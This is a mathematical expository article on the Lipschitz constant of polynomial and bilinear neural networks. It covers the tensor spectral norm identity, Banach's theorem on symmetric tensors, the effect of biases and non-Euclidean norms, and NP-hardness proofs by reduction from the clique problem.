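# Estimating the Lipschitz Constant of Polynomial and Bilinear Networks

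## What is a polynomial network, and when is its Lipschitz constant finite?

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label. Its Lipschitz constant measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. If the constant is 5, moving the input by a distance of 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.5. Researchers study this constant largely because of adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input that are too small for a person to notice but still make a classifier change its answer. A Lipschitz constant sets a minimum size for any change that could do this. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, also connect it with how well a network performs on new data and how training behaves.

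A polynomial network uses only additions and multiplications, so each of its outputs is a polynomial in the inputs. Most other networks get their nonlinearity from an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Polynomials are smooth everywhere, so their sensitivity to input changes can be analyzed exactly with algebra. Unless they are linear, they can also get steeper without limit as the input grows, so a nonlinear polynomial network has a finite Lipschitz constant only over a restricted set of inputs, such as a bounded region.

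### The constant and the Jacobian

Let f be a function with n inputs and m outputs, and let X be the input domain, the set of inputs under consideration. The Lipschitz constant of f over X is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all x and y in X.

The bars stand for length, normally Euclidean. Work on images often uses the ℓ∞ norm instead, which is the largest absolute entry of a vector, because bounding it limits how much any single pixel can change.

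Nobody can check all pairs of points, but derivatives make that unnecessary. The Jacobian J(x) is the m × n matrix of partial derivatives at x, and a small step h in the input moves the output by roughly J(x)h. The operator norm ‖J(x)‖ is the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch a vector. For Euclidean length it equals the largest singular value of the matrix, the form in which *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) uses it; for the ℓ∞ norm it is the largest sum of absolute values along a row. If f has a continuous derivative and X is convex, meaning that X contains the straight segment between any two of its points, then

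L = the supremum of ‖J(x)‖ over x in X.

The change f(y) − f(x) is the integral of J(x + t(y − x))(y − x) for t from 0 to 1, so its length is at most ‖y − x‖ times the largest ‖J‖ on the segment from x to y. This gives the upper bound on L. For the lower bound, take any point x and let u be the unit vector that J(x) stretches most. As t shrinks to 0, the ratio of output change to input change between x and x + tu approaches ‖J(x)‖, so L must be at least ‖J(x)‖.

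The formula can fail if the domain is not convex. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, note that an earlier paper left this condition out of its theorem although the proof relied on it. For example, the polynomial 3x² − 2x³ equals 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, and it is flat at both points. If the domain consists of two intervals of half-width 0.01 around 0 and 1, the slope never exceeds about 0.06, but the Lipschitz constant is at least 1 because the function rises by 1 between x = 0 and x = 1. The formula holds on the domains that matter for polynomial networks, balls and cubes, because they are convex. Polynomial networks are also smooth, so the ordinary Jacobian is enough, whereas Nazarov and colleagues have to replace it with a set-valued generalization for ReLU networks, whose derivative jumps.

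### Why only an upper bound can certify

The exact Lipschitz constant is rarely available, and only an upper bound on it can give a guarantee. For example, a classifier with two labels and a single input x between −1 and 1 might have a margin of 0.7 − x², where the margin is the score of the predicted label minus the score of the rival. At x = 0.5 the margin is 0.45. The slope is −2x, so the Lipschitz constant over the domain is 2, and the margin cannot reach zero within a distance of 0.45/2 = 0.225. The prediction actually flips at a distance of about 0.337. An upper bound of 4 on the constant would give a radius of about 0.11, which is smaller than necessary but still valid.

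Suppose someone estimates the constant by sampling slopes at points that all happen to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The largest slope found is at most 1. An estimate of 1 gives a certified radius of 0.45, but this certificate is false because the radius extends to x = 0.95, where the margin is about −0.2 and the label has already changed.

Taking the largest Jacobian norm from a finite sample never overestimates the Lipschitz constant, because that norm cannot exceed the supremum. *RecurJac* (2018) objects that CLEVER, an earlier sampling method for robustness, does not guarantee that the radius it computes is safe. CLEVER fits an extreme value distribution to randomly sampled gradients, as *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes. The fit may estimate the maximum well, but it does not guarantee an upper bound.

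Sampled estimates carry no guarantee, but they are often more accurate than certified upper bounds. On small ReLU networks, Nazarov and colleagues found that estimates from 50,000 samples were close to the exact constant, while LipSDP, a method that computes guaranteed upper bounds by convex optimization, gave values far above it. On one larger network for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the upper bound was at least 356% above the sampled estimate. The exact constant for that network is unknown, but it lies between the two figures. Sampling is still a good way to find out how loose an upper bound might be.

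### The bilinear layer and its tensor

The simplest polynomial network with any nonlinearity is the bilinear layer. It descends from the gated linear unit, a component of many current transformers (the architecture behind large language models). A gated linear unit multiplies two linear functions of the input entry by entry, after passing one of them through an activation σ: the output is P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)), where ⊙ is the entrywise product and W, V and P are weight matrices. Dropping σ leaves

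f(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)).

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, rewrite this layer as a three-way array of numbers, or third-order tensor. If wₐ and vₐ are row a of W and of V, written as column vectors, then hidden unit a computes (wₐᵀx)(vₐᵀx) = xᵀ(wₐvₐᵀ)x. Output k is the sum of the hidden units weighted by row k of P, which equals xᵀMₖx, where Mₖ = Σₐ Pₖₐwₐvₐᵀ.

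Only the symmetric part of the matrix Mₖ affects the output. Any square matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part ½(M + Mᵀ) and an antisymmetric part N = ½(M − Mᵀ). Since xᵀNx is a single number, it equals its own transpose xᵀNᵀx, which is −xᵀNx, so it must be zero. The bilinear tensor B therefore keeps just the symmetric slices Bₖ = ½(Mₖ + Mₖᵀ), and output k is xᵀBₖx.

Using the symmetric matrix B matters for sensitivity because the gradient of xᵀMx is (M + Mᵀ)x = 2Bx, which differs from 2Mx when M is not symmetric. For example, the product x₁x₂ can be stored as a matrix M with a single 1 in row 1, column 2. At the point (0, 1), 2Mx is (2, 0), twice as long as the true gradient (1, 0). With symmetric slices, row k of the Jacobian is 2xᵀBₖ, and the Lipschitz constant over a ball is a multiple of a norm of B.

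*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses a classical correspondence between symmetric tensors and polynomials to show that two such layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric tensors agree. Different weights can give the same function. For example, the output stays the same if we exchange W and V, or if we multiply a row of W by 10 and divide the matching row of V by 10. Since the Lipschitz constant is a property of the function, it depends on the weights only through B.

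A small network makes all this concrete:

f(x) = (x₁x₂, x₂x₃, x₃x₁).

It has three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs. As a bilinear layer, its W and P are both the 3 × 3 identity matrix, and V is the cyclic shift that sends (x₁, x₂, x₃) to (x₂, x₃, x₁). With semicolons between rows, the weights are

W = P = [1 0 0; 0 1 0; 0 0 1] and V = [0 1 0; 0 0 1; 1 0 0].

The matrix M₁ has a single 1 in row 1, column 2, and symmetrizing splits it into two halves. The three slices are

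B₁ = [0 ½ 0; ½ 0 0; 0 0 0],
B₂ = [0 0 0; 0 0 ½; 0 ½ 0],
B₃ = [0 0 ½; 0 0 0; ½ 0 0].

Six of the tensor's 27 entries are nonzero. Each row of the Jacobian is twice the corresponding slice multiplied by x, so the rows are (x₂, x₁, 0), (0, x₃, x₂) and (x₃, 0, x₁).

Many layers also add constants, called biases, before the multiplication, which gives (Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c). The usual approach is to append a 1 to the input and attach b and c to W and V as extra columns, so that the same algebra applies to the longer vector. Because the appended 1 is fixed, a Lipschitz constant computed as if it could vary is still a valid upper bound, but it may be larger than necessary.

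### Higher degrees: CCP, NCP and monomial activations

A general polynomial of degree d in n inputs needs a tensor with nᵈ entries for the top-degree part of each output. For a 28 × 28 greyscale image and degree four, that is about 378 billion entries, or about a twenty-fourth of that after removing duplicates. Practical polynomial networks never store this tensor and instead represent it implicitly with a few matrices. The survey *Hadamard product in deep learning* (Chrysos, Wu and colleagues, 2025), named after the entrywise product, describes several ways to do this.

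Two of these constructions come up most often in work on robustness. The coupled CP decomposition, or CCP, takes its name from a standard way of writing a tensor as a sum of simple products. It starts with y₁ = U₁x and repeats the step

yᵢ = (Uᵢx) ⊙ yᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ₋₁

up to i = d, after which the output is Qy_d + β. Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, work with this recursion. Each step raises the degree by one, and the added term yᵢ₋₁ keeps the lower-degree terms alive. Zhu, Latorre and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling the Complexity and Lipschitz Constant Improves Polynomial Nets*, absorb the constants into a longer input z = (x, 1) and enlarged matrices, which gives the compact form

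f(z) = C((U₁z) ⊙ (U₂z) ⊙ … ⊙ (U_d z)).

For d = 2 this is the bilinear layer, with U₁, U₂ and C in the roles of W, V and P.

The nested version, NCP, mixes the hidden units between multiplications:

h₁ = (A₁z) ⊙ s, hᵢ = (Aᵢz) ⊙ (Sᵢhᵢ₋₁), f(z) = Ch_d.

In a CCP network, each hidden unit is a product of d linear functions of the input. In an NCP network, each hidden unit can also depend on all the partial products from the previous step, through the matrices Sᵢ. Zhu and colleagues derive Lipschitz bounds for both families from the norms of their matrices.

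A different route keeps the ordinary layered design and makes the activation a power. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, study networks that alternate linear maps with the operation of raising every entry to a power r, which may differ from layer to layer. The degree of the whole network is the product of these powers. With squares, the difference from bilinear layers is only one of bookkeeping. A square is a bilinear unit whose two rows coincide, and in the other direction

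(wᵀx)(vᵀx) = ¼[((w + v)ᵀx)² − ((w − v)ᵀx)²],

so two squared units replace one bilinear unit.

Each stacked bilinear layer doubles the degree of the network's output, so one layer gives a quadratic, two give a quartic, and ℓ layers reach degree 2^ℓ. A CCP or NCP block of d steps reaches only degree d, but stacking these blocks multiplies their degrees.

### Where such networks are in use

Polynomial activations long had a poor reputation, partly because of a classical theorem that networks of fixed depth and unlimited width can approximate every continuous function only if the activation is not a polynomial. The theorem does not apply when depth can grow, and *Polynomial, trigonometric, and tropical activations* (2025) reports that deep networks with polynomial activations are trainable in practice.

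Networks without activation functions have advanced furthest in image recognition. Cheng, Chrysos and colleagues (2024), in *Multilinear Operator Networks*, built the image model MONet without activation functions. Wang, Gregory and Chrysos (2026), in *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition*, then replaced the standard modules of a modern vision architecture with multiplicative ones, including one of exactly the bilinear form. Their main models match or beat comparable networks with activations, but they are not strictly polynomials because they retain layer normalization, which divides by a standard deviation computed from the current input. The paper also includes a fully polynomial variant with 26 million parameters, which correctly classifies 82.7% of ImageNet's test photographs, compared with 83.9% for the version with layer normalization and 77.7% for the best earlier fully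 polynomial model.

In language models, usually only one kind of layer is polynomial. Pearce and colleagues found that transformers with bilinear layers reach the same loss as those with the usual gated layers when trained for the same time, and do marginally worse when trained on the same amount of data. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) fine-tuned an existing small language model, TinyLlama-1.1B, into a bilinear variant. Attention in such models normally still contains an exponential, but Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues remove it by using an attention layer that is a polynomial of degree five.

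Encrypted computation has a stricter need for polynomials. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read, but the schemes used for this support only addition and multiplication. Existing networks therefore need polynomial substitutes for their activations. *AEGIS* (2026) runs transformers on encrypted text with high-degree approximations, and *AutoPoly-HE* (2026) automates the choice of polynomial for each model and dataset. A network that is polynomial from the start would need no substitutes, although Wang and colleagues leave encrypted deployment of their network to future work.

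### Why the input domain has to be bounded

A ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant over all of space. ReLU itself has constant 1, a matrix has its operator norm, and the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants. A polynomial substitute for ReLU loses this property at once. For x²,

|x² − y²| / |x − y| = |x + y|,

and this ratio exceeds any number once x and y are large enough. The same happens for every polynomial of degree two or more: at least one entry of its Jacobian is a polynomial that is not constant, and such a polynomial is unbounded. On a bounded domain, by contrast, the Jacobian is bounded too, and the constant is finite.

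For a polynomial network, a "global" constant can therefore only mean one that covers a declared ball or cube of inputs, while a local constant covers a neighbourhood of one given input. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* instead uses "global" to mean the entire input space, which makes sense for ReLU networks. Zhu and colleagues state their main bounds for inputs with entries between −1 and 1, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues for entries between 0 and 1.

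How much the choice matters depends on the degree. Call f homogeneous of degree d if f(tx) = tᵈf(x) for every number t, as holds for a bilinear layer without biases (d = 2) or a stack of them. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives J(tx) = tᵈ⁻¹J(x). Every point of the ball of radius R around the origin is R times a point of the unit ball, so the Jacobian formula yields

L(R) = R^(d−1) · L(1).

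Doubling the radius doubles the Lipschitz constant of a single bilinear layer. Five stacked bilinear layers have degree 32, so doubling the radius multiplies their constant by 2³¹, or roughly two billion. Wang and colleagues saw a related effect in training, where products of large values compounded from layer to layer and made early versions unstable until they added mechanisms to limit the growth.

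The Lipschitz constant also depends on the shape of the domain. The cube of 28 × 28 images with entries between −1 and 1 contains the unit ball, but its corners lie at Euclidean distance 28 from the origin. For a homogeneous polynomial of degree four, the Euclidean constant over that cube can be between 1 and 28³ = 21,952 times the constant over the unit ball. Two published constants are therefore comparable only if they use the same domain and norms.

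Biases add terms of lower degree, so the Lipschitz constant no longer follows an exact power law in the radius R. For example, the constant of x² + x over [−R, R] is 2R + 1, which is roughly proportional to R only when R is large. The network f(x) = (x₁x₂, x₂x₃, x₃x₁) has no biases and is homogeneous of degree two, so its constant over a ball of radius R is R times its constant over the unit ball.

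## Why is the exact constant a tensor norm?

For a bilinear layer without biases, the Lipschitz constant over a ball of radius R is R times the constant over the unit ball, so it is enough to compute the constant for the unit ball. That constant is twice the spectral norm of the bilinear tensor B, and also twice the length of the longest output the layer produces from a unit input.

### From the Jacobian to three unit vectors

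Row k of the Jacobian J(x) is 2(Bₖx)ᵀ. If the input moves from x in the direction of a unit vector y, output k therefore changes at the rate 2xᵀBₖy. The operator norm ‖J(x)‖ is the length of this vector of rates for the worst direction y. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of any vector v is the largest value of uᵀv over unit vectors u, so

‖J(x)‖ = 2 · max over unit u, y of Σₖ uₖ xᵀBₖy.

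This norm grows in proportion to ‖x‖, so its maximum over the unit ball lies on the surface. Hence

L = 2 · max over unit u, x, y of Σₖ uₖ xᵀBₖy = 2‖B‖.

The maximum in this formula, taken over one unit vector in each of the three slots, is by definition the tensor spectral norm. The vector x is the input at which the layer is most sensitive, y is the perturbation direction that changes the output most, and u is the direction in which the output then moves. *Complexity and computation for the spectral norm and nuclear norm* (Hu, Jiang and Li, 2023) eliminates u by using Cauchy–Schwarz in the other direction, writing the squared norm as the maximum of Σₖ (xᵀBₖy)² over unit x and y.

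### Why one input vector is enough

Let F(x, y) be the vector with entries xᵀBₖy, so that F(x, x) = f(x), and let M be the largest value of ‖f(x)‖ on the unit sphere. Setting y = x shows that ‖B‖ is at least M. For the other direction, the slices Bₖ are symmetric, so F(x, y) = F(y, x), and expanding the squares gives

F(x, y) = ¼ [f(x + y) − f(x − y)].

Since f is homogeneous of degree two, ‖f(v)‖ ≤ M‖v‖² for every vector v. For unit x and y it follows that

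‖F(x, y)‖ ≤ ¼ M (‖x + y‖² + ‖x − y‖²) = ¼ M (2‖x‖² + 2‖y‖²) = M.

So ‖B‖ = M, and the Lipschitz constant over a ball of radius R is 2RM.

The argument works only if the slices are symmetric. For the single output x₁x₂, the unsymmetrized matrix would give a Lipschitz constant of 2 instead of the correct 1. Length must also be Euclidean, because the middle step uses the parallelogram law, which fails for other norms.

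Along a ray from the origin, f(tx) = t²f(x), so moving outward from a unit vector x changes the output at the rate 2‖f(x)‖. The equality L = 2M means that no sideways step anywhere in the ball changes the output faster than an outward step at the unit vector where ‖f(x)‖ is largest. A sideways step can match that rate, however. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 0), an outward step leaves the output at zero, but a step in the direction (0, 1) changes it at rate 1, which is the full Lipschitz constant. *Best rank one approximation of real symmetric tensors can be chosen symmetric* (Friedland, 2011) shows that a symmetric matrix allows this equality exactly when its largest and smallest eigenvalues are negatives of each other, as ½ and −½ are here.

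### The constant of the example network

For f(x) = (x₁x₂, x₂x₃, x₃x₁), write pᵢ = xᵢ². On the unit sphere the pᵢ are nonnegative and add up to 1, and the squared output length is

‖f(x)‖² = p₁p₂ + p₂p₃ + p₃p₁ = ½ [1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃²)].

The sum of squares is smallest when all three pᵢ equal 1/3, which makes the squared length 1/3. So M = 1/√3, and the Lipschitz constant over the unit ball is

L = 2/√3 ≈ 1.155.

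We can confirm this from the Jacobian. At x = (1, 1, 1)/√3, its rows are (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), each divided by √3. It maps x to (2/√3)x, and its other two singular values are 1/√3, so its norm is 2/√3. At (1, 0, 0), the norm is only 1.

No pair of points in the ball attains the ratio 2/√3. The point (1, 1, 1)/√3 and the point a distance s from it toward the origin give a ratio of (2 − s)/√3. This is 1.097 for s = 0.1 and 1.149 for s = 0.01, and it approaches 2/√3 ≈ 1.155 as s goes to 0.

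### Higher degrees and Banach's theorem

The same reasoning covers any homogeneous polynomial map f of degree d. It has a unique symmetric coefficient tensor, which defines a map F with d interchangeable input slots such that f(x) = F(x, …, x). Differentiating gives one equal term for each slot:

J(x)y = d · F(x, …, x, y).

Chatzakou and Sarantopoulos (2021) state this formula for general normed spaces in *Estimates for polynomial norms on Banach spaces*. Choosing y = x in the formula shows that the Lipschitz constant L over the unit ball is at least d times the largest output length M. Allowing a different unit vector in every slot shows that L is at most d times the spectral norm of the tensor.

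These two bounds are equal by a theorem that Stefan Banach proved in 1938. For a symmetric tensor and Euclidean length, the maximum over separately chosen unit vectors in all the slots equals the maximum absolute value with the same unit vector x in every slot. If the value at x is negative, replacing x by −x in one slot makes it positive, so the vectors agree only up to sign. The theorem extends the fact that the largest singular value of a symmetric matrix is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, and *Characterizing Real-Valued Multivariate Complex Polynomials and Their Symmetric Tensor Representations* (2015) states it for tensors in the same terms. Friedland and Wang (2018) report in *Spectral norm of a symmetric tensor and its computation* that mathematicians and physicists have rediscovered it several times. Some recent papers, such as Tang, Han and Zhang (2026), *From Reverse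 Detection–Estimation Gaps to Computational Lower Bounds for Norm Approximation*, define the norm of a symmetric tensor with a single repeated vector.

The Lipschitz constant requires only part of the theorem, since x already fills all slots but one. This part has a short proof for a single output f with |f| ≤ M on the unit sphere:

1. Take a unit vector x, and let w be a unit vector perpendicular to x such that the gradient at x lies in the plane of x and w.
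2. Follow f around the unit circle in that plane: g(θ) = f(x cos θ + w sin θ). This is a trigonometric polynomial of degree at most d with values between −M and M.
3. A classical inequality of Szegő for such functions gives g′(0)² + d²g(0)² ≤ d²M².
4. The outward component of the gradient is d·f(x) = d·g(0), and the sideways component is g′(0). The length of the gradient is therefore at most dM.

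With several outputs, the same proof applies to the combination Σₖ uₖfₖ for each unit vector u. Banach's full theorem then follows by induction on the number of slots, as Chatzakou and Sarantopoulos explain. The result for a homogeneous network is

L(R) = d · R^(d−1) · ‖T‖ = d · R^(d−1) · M,

where T is the coefficient tensor, with one slot for the output and d for the input.

Only the input slots of T are symmetric, so the output vector u may differ from x. The example network reaches its maximum at both (1, 1, 1)/√3 and x = (1, 1, −1)/√3. At the second point, its output is (1, −1, −1)/3, so u = (1, −1, −1)/√3, which is neither x nor −x. Friedland's theorem covers this case because it guarantees that a tensor symmetric in some of its slots has a maximizer with equal vectors, up to sign, in those slots.

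*A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020) proves the upper bound without derivatives. It starts from F(x, …, x) and replaces one copy of x at a time with y. Each of the d replacements changes the value by at most ‖T‖·‖x − y‖. The paper states the bound for inputs on the unit sphere, where it can be far from exact. For example, ‖x‖² is constant on the sphere, so its Lipschitz constant is 0 there but 2 on the ball.

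Bubeck and colleagues use tensor norms to study how sensitive a network must be if it memorizes random data. Their data are n random points on the unit sphere in D dimensions, each with a random label of +1 or −1. A network with one hidden layer and activation tᵈ is a single symmetric tensor T. If it fits all the labels, then with high probability ‖T‖ is at least c√(n/Dᵈ⁻¹), where c depends only on d, no matter how many hidden units the network has. For squared activations and k hidden units, they have a stronger bound of c√(nD)/k. The Lipschitz constant over the unit ball is L = d‖T‖, so multiplying either bound by d gives a lower bound on L.

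### Biases and lower-degree terms

For a layer with biases, let B̃ be the symmetric tensor in terms of the extended input z = (x, 1). If x ranges over a ball of radius R, then z has length at most √(R² + 1), and

L ≤ 2 √(R² + 1) · ‖B̃‖.

This bound can be too high because the appended 1 is fixed. For x² + x on [−1, 1], the matrix is [1 ½; ½ 0], with norm 1.207. This gives a bound of 3.41, but the true constant is 3. Adding 10 to the output leaves the true constant unchanged but raises the bound to about 28.

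Deleting the appended coordinate from the slot that holds the perturbation direction y avoids this problem. In the example, this leaves the row (1, ½), which has length 1.118, and the bound becomes 3.16 regardless of the constant in the output. But the two input slots now have different sizes, so Banach's theorem no longer applies and the bound no longer reduces to an output length.

Another option is to split the polynomial by degree. If T_q is the coefficient tensor of the part of degree q, adding up the constants of the parts gives

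L ≤ Σ_q q · R^(q−1) · ‖T_q‖, with q running from 1 to d.

For x² + x, this bound gives 3, the exact value. The bound can also be too large, because parts of different degree may cancel. For example, (2/3)x³ − x has slope 2x² − 1, which stays between −1 and 1 on the same interval, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, while the bound gives 2 + 1 = 3. The exact constant is even smaller than that of the cubic term alone, which is 2. Cancellation is limited, though, because the argument of Bubeck and colleagues implies that the constant over the unit ball is at least ‖T_q‖ for every q ≥ 1, up to a factor that depends only on the degree.

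With lower-degree terms, the largest output also no longer determines the Lipschitz constant. On the interval from −1 to 1, the polynomial 2x² − 1 never exceeds 1 in absolute value, yet its slope reaches 4, while the homogeneous rule would give 2. In general, Chatzakou and Sarantopoulos report that the derivative of a degree-d polynomial on the unit ball can be as large as d² times the largest output, compared with d times for a homogeneous polynomial under the Euclidean norm.

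Setting all biases to zero recovers the exact identity. A method that computed the Lipschitz constant of every layer with biases would therefore also compute tensor spectral norms. *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard* (Hillar and Lim, 2013) proves that computing these norms is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist.

### Stacked layers

A stack of ℓ bilinear layers without biases has degree 2^ℓ, so its constant over the unit ball is 2^ℓ times the spectral norm of one large tensor. For a realistic network, that tensor is too large to write down, even if each repeated entry is written only once. By a formula from Friedland and Wang, three layers on 28 × 28 images need about 3.7 × 10¹⁸ distinct coefficients per output, and five layers with only ten inputs need about 350 million.

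The version of the identity in terms of output length does not require the tensor. Running the network on any unit vector x gives the lower bound 2^ℓ‖f(x)‖ on the Lipschitz constant, and the best x makes this bound exact. Applying the example network twice, for instance, gives

f(f(x)) = x₁x₂x₃ · (x₂, x₃, x₁).

On the unit sphere, the length of this output is |x₁x₂x₃|, which is largest when x₁² = x₂² = x₃² = 1/3. The maximum is 1/(3√3) ≈ 0.192, and the constant is four times that, about 0.770. The two-layer network is less sensitive than the single layer because the first layer shrinks every unit input to a length of at most 0.577.

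For larger networks, the difficulty is finding the best x. Iterative searches usually stop at a local maximum, which gives only a lower bound on the constant. Zhu and colleagues obtain an upper bound without forming the tensor. They use the product rule to write the Jacobian after each multiplication in terms of the Jacobian before it, and bound every term by norms of the weight matrices. Bounding each term this way can make the final bound looser.

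### Norms other than the Euclidean

With another norm, such as ℓ∞ for images, the first half of the derivation still works, so the constant of a bilinear layer is twice the largest value of ‖F(x, y)‖ over x and y in the unit ball of that norm. The second half can fail, because two different vectors x and y in the ball may give a larger value than any single vector used for both.

On the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the largest absolute output of x₁² − x₂² is 1, so the Euclidean rule would give a constant of 2. But the points (1, 1 − t) and (1 − t, 1) are t apart in the ℓ∞ norm, and their outputs differ by 4t − 2t². As t approaches 0, the ratio approaches 4, which is the true constant. A certificate based on 2 would therefore give twice the radius that the true constant supports. The Euclidean rule happens to give the right value for the example network, whose largest output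 entry over the cube with entries between −1 and 1 is 1 and whose ℓ∞ constant is exactly 2.

For degree d, the maximum with independent vectors is at most dᵈ/d! times the maximum with one repeated vector. This factor is 2 for quadratics and about 10.7 for degree four. *Tensor norms on ordered normed spaces, polarization constants, and exchangeable distributions* (Janson, 2018) shows that the product x₁x₂⋯x_d reaches this limit in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values. For real inputs, only norms that come from an inner product, such as Euclidean length, guarantee that the two maxima are equal for every symmetric tensor.

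The Lipschitz constant grows by much less than this worst case, because only one slot differs from the rest. Chatzakou and Sarantopoulos prove a bound which implies that, in any norm, the Lipschitz constant L of a homogeneous polynomial of degree d is at most d√(dᵈ/(d−1)ᵈ⁻¹) times its largest output M. In the Euclidean norm L = dM, so the extra factor is 2 for a single bilinear layer and about 3.1 for two. For five layers, with degree 32, it is about 9.3, whereas dᵈ/d! is more than five trillion.

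## How hard is the constant to compute or approximate?

In complexity theory, an algorithm counts as fast if its number of steps grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Nearly all complexity theorists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

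Reducing a known NP-hard problem to computing a network's Lipschitz constant proves that the constant is NP-hard to compute. A network with a single bilinear layer and no biases is enough for this reduction.

### Reading cliques off a Lipschitz constant

A clique in a graph is a set of vertices with an edge between every two of them, and the clique number ω is the size of the largest clique. Deciding whether a graph has a clique of a given size was among the first problems proved NP-hard, in 1972.

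Given a graph, build a bilinear layer with one input per vertex and one output xᵢxⱼ for each edge {i, j}. In the row for that edge, W has a single 1 in column i and V has a single 1 in column j, while P is the identity matrix. On the unit sphere the numbers pᵢ = xᵢ² are nonnegative and add up to 1, and the squared length of the output is the sum of pᵢpⱼ over all edges. A theorem that Motzkin and Straus published in 1965 gives the maximum of this sum:

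max Σ pᵢpⱼ = ½ (1 − 1/ω).

To prove this, suppose two vertices without an edge between them both have positive weight. The sum contains no product of their weights, so it changes linearly as weight moves from one to the other. Moving all of it in the better direction therefore never lowers the sum. Repeating this step leaves weight only on a clique. If the clique has k vertices, the sum is largest when their weights are equal, as in the example network, and its value is then ½(1 − 1/k). This value increases with k, so the largest clique gives the maximum.

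The Lipschitz constant over the unit ball is twice the largest output length, so

L² = 2 (1 − 1/ω), or equivalently ω = 2/(2 − L²).

Anyone who could compute L quickly could therefore compute clique numbers quickly.

The example network f(x) = (x₁x₂, x₂x₃, x₃x₁) is the layer for a triangle, which has ω = 3, so the formula gives L² = 4/3 and L = 2/√3, as before. If we arrange four inputs in a square and take the products along its sides, the largest clique is a single edge and L = 1. Adding one diagonal creates triangles and raises L to 1.155, and adding the other raises it to 1.225. L depends much less on the number of outputs than on which inputs are multiplied together. If we split 1,000 inputs into two groups of 500 and multiply every input in one group by every input in the other, the layer has 250,000 outputs. Its graph contains no triangle, so L = 1, the same as for the single product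 x₁x₂.

### How fine an approximation the reduction rules out

The constant is 1.342 for a graph with clique number ω = 10 and 1.348 for one with ω = 11, so an algorithm has to be accurate to about half a percent to tell them apart. In general, the constants for consecutive clique numbers differ by a relative amount of about 1/(2ω²), which is 0.005% at ω = 100. But every graph with at least one edge has a constant between 1 and √2, so always answering √2 overestimates the constant by at most about 41% on these layers.

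Combining the same construction with a stronger theorem about cliques gives a stronger hardness result. Hillar and Lim quote a result of Håstad and Zuckerman which implies that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate ω within a factor of v^(1−ε) on graphs with v vertices, for any ε > 0. An upper bound on L with relative error δ determines 1/ω to within 3δ, and therefore ω to within a factor of 1 + 3δv. If a polynomial-time algorithm achieved an error δ that shrank like v^(−0.01), this would contradict the theorem for large v. The same holds for any negative power of v, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can make the error shrink at a polynomial rate, however slow. This argument doesn't rule out a fixed error of 1%, which gives a factor proportional to v.

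Hillar and Lim's own proof uses a variant of the clique layer. Their inputs are rational numbers, as a digital computer requires, but √(2(1 − 1/ω)) is usually irrational. They repeat each edge output twice and add l further outputs, each equal to ‖x‖²/l. On the unit sphere the squared output length then has the maximum

1 + 1/l − 1/ω,

which equals 1 exactly when l = ω. Trying l = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and asking each time whether the spectral norm of the tensor is 1, reveals the clique number. It follows that for any fixed nonzero rational σ, deciding whether a three-way tensor has spectral norm σ is NP-hard.

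Approximating the norm to within a relative error of about 1/(2N²), where N is the size of the input, is also NP-hard. For a layer with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small greyscale image, this error is below one part in a million. The result excludes a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, which is an algorithm that reaches any relative error ε in time polynomial in both N and 1/ε. It does not exclude an algorithm with running time N^(1/ε), which is polynomial for every fixed ε.

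Full symmetry of the tensor does not remove the hardness, and neither does restricting the network to one output, once the degree is at least three. For a bilinear layer f with constant L, introduce a new input yₖ for each output and form the single cubic polynomial

g(x, y) = Σₖ yₖ fₖ(x).

If x has squared length a, then g is at most a√(1 − a) times the largest output length of f. This bound is largest at a = 2/3, which gives g a constant of exactly L/√3 over the unit ball. Hillar and Lim use a cubic of this form, due to Nesterov, in their proof for symmetric tensors. With one output and degree two, however, the tensor is a symmetric matrix and its norm is easy to compute.

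### Exact thresholds may be harder than NP

*Tensor Spectral Threshold is ∃ℝ-Hard* (Majumdar, 2026) strengthens the hardness result for exact computation to ∃ℝ-hardness for symmetric tensors with four slots. The class ∃ℝ consists of the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP and may be larger.

The construction starts from quadratic forms q₁, …, q_r and asks whether they have a common zero on the unit sphere. For a large enough number B, the polynomial

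p(z) = B‖z‖⁴ − Σᵢ qᵢ(z)²

is nonnegative, and its maximum on the sphere equals B exactly when such a zero exists. Two stacked bilinear layers can compute p: the first produces ‖z‖² and the forms qᵢ, and the second squares them and adds them with the right signs. The Lipschitz constant over the unit ball is then 4B if the forms have a common zero, and smaller if they do not. Majumdar takes one hardness result from earlier work as given, for quartic equations on a cube, and proves the rest directly.

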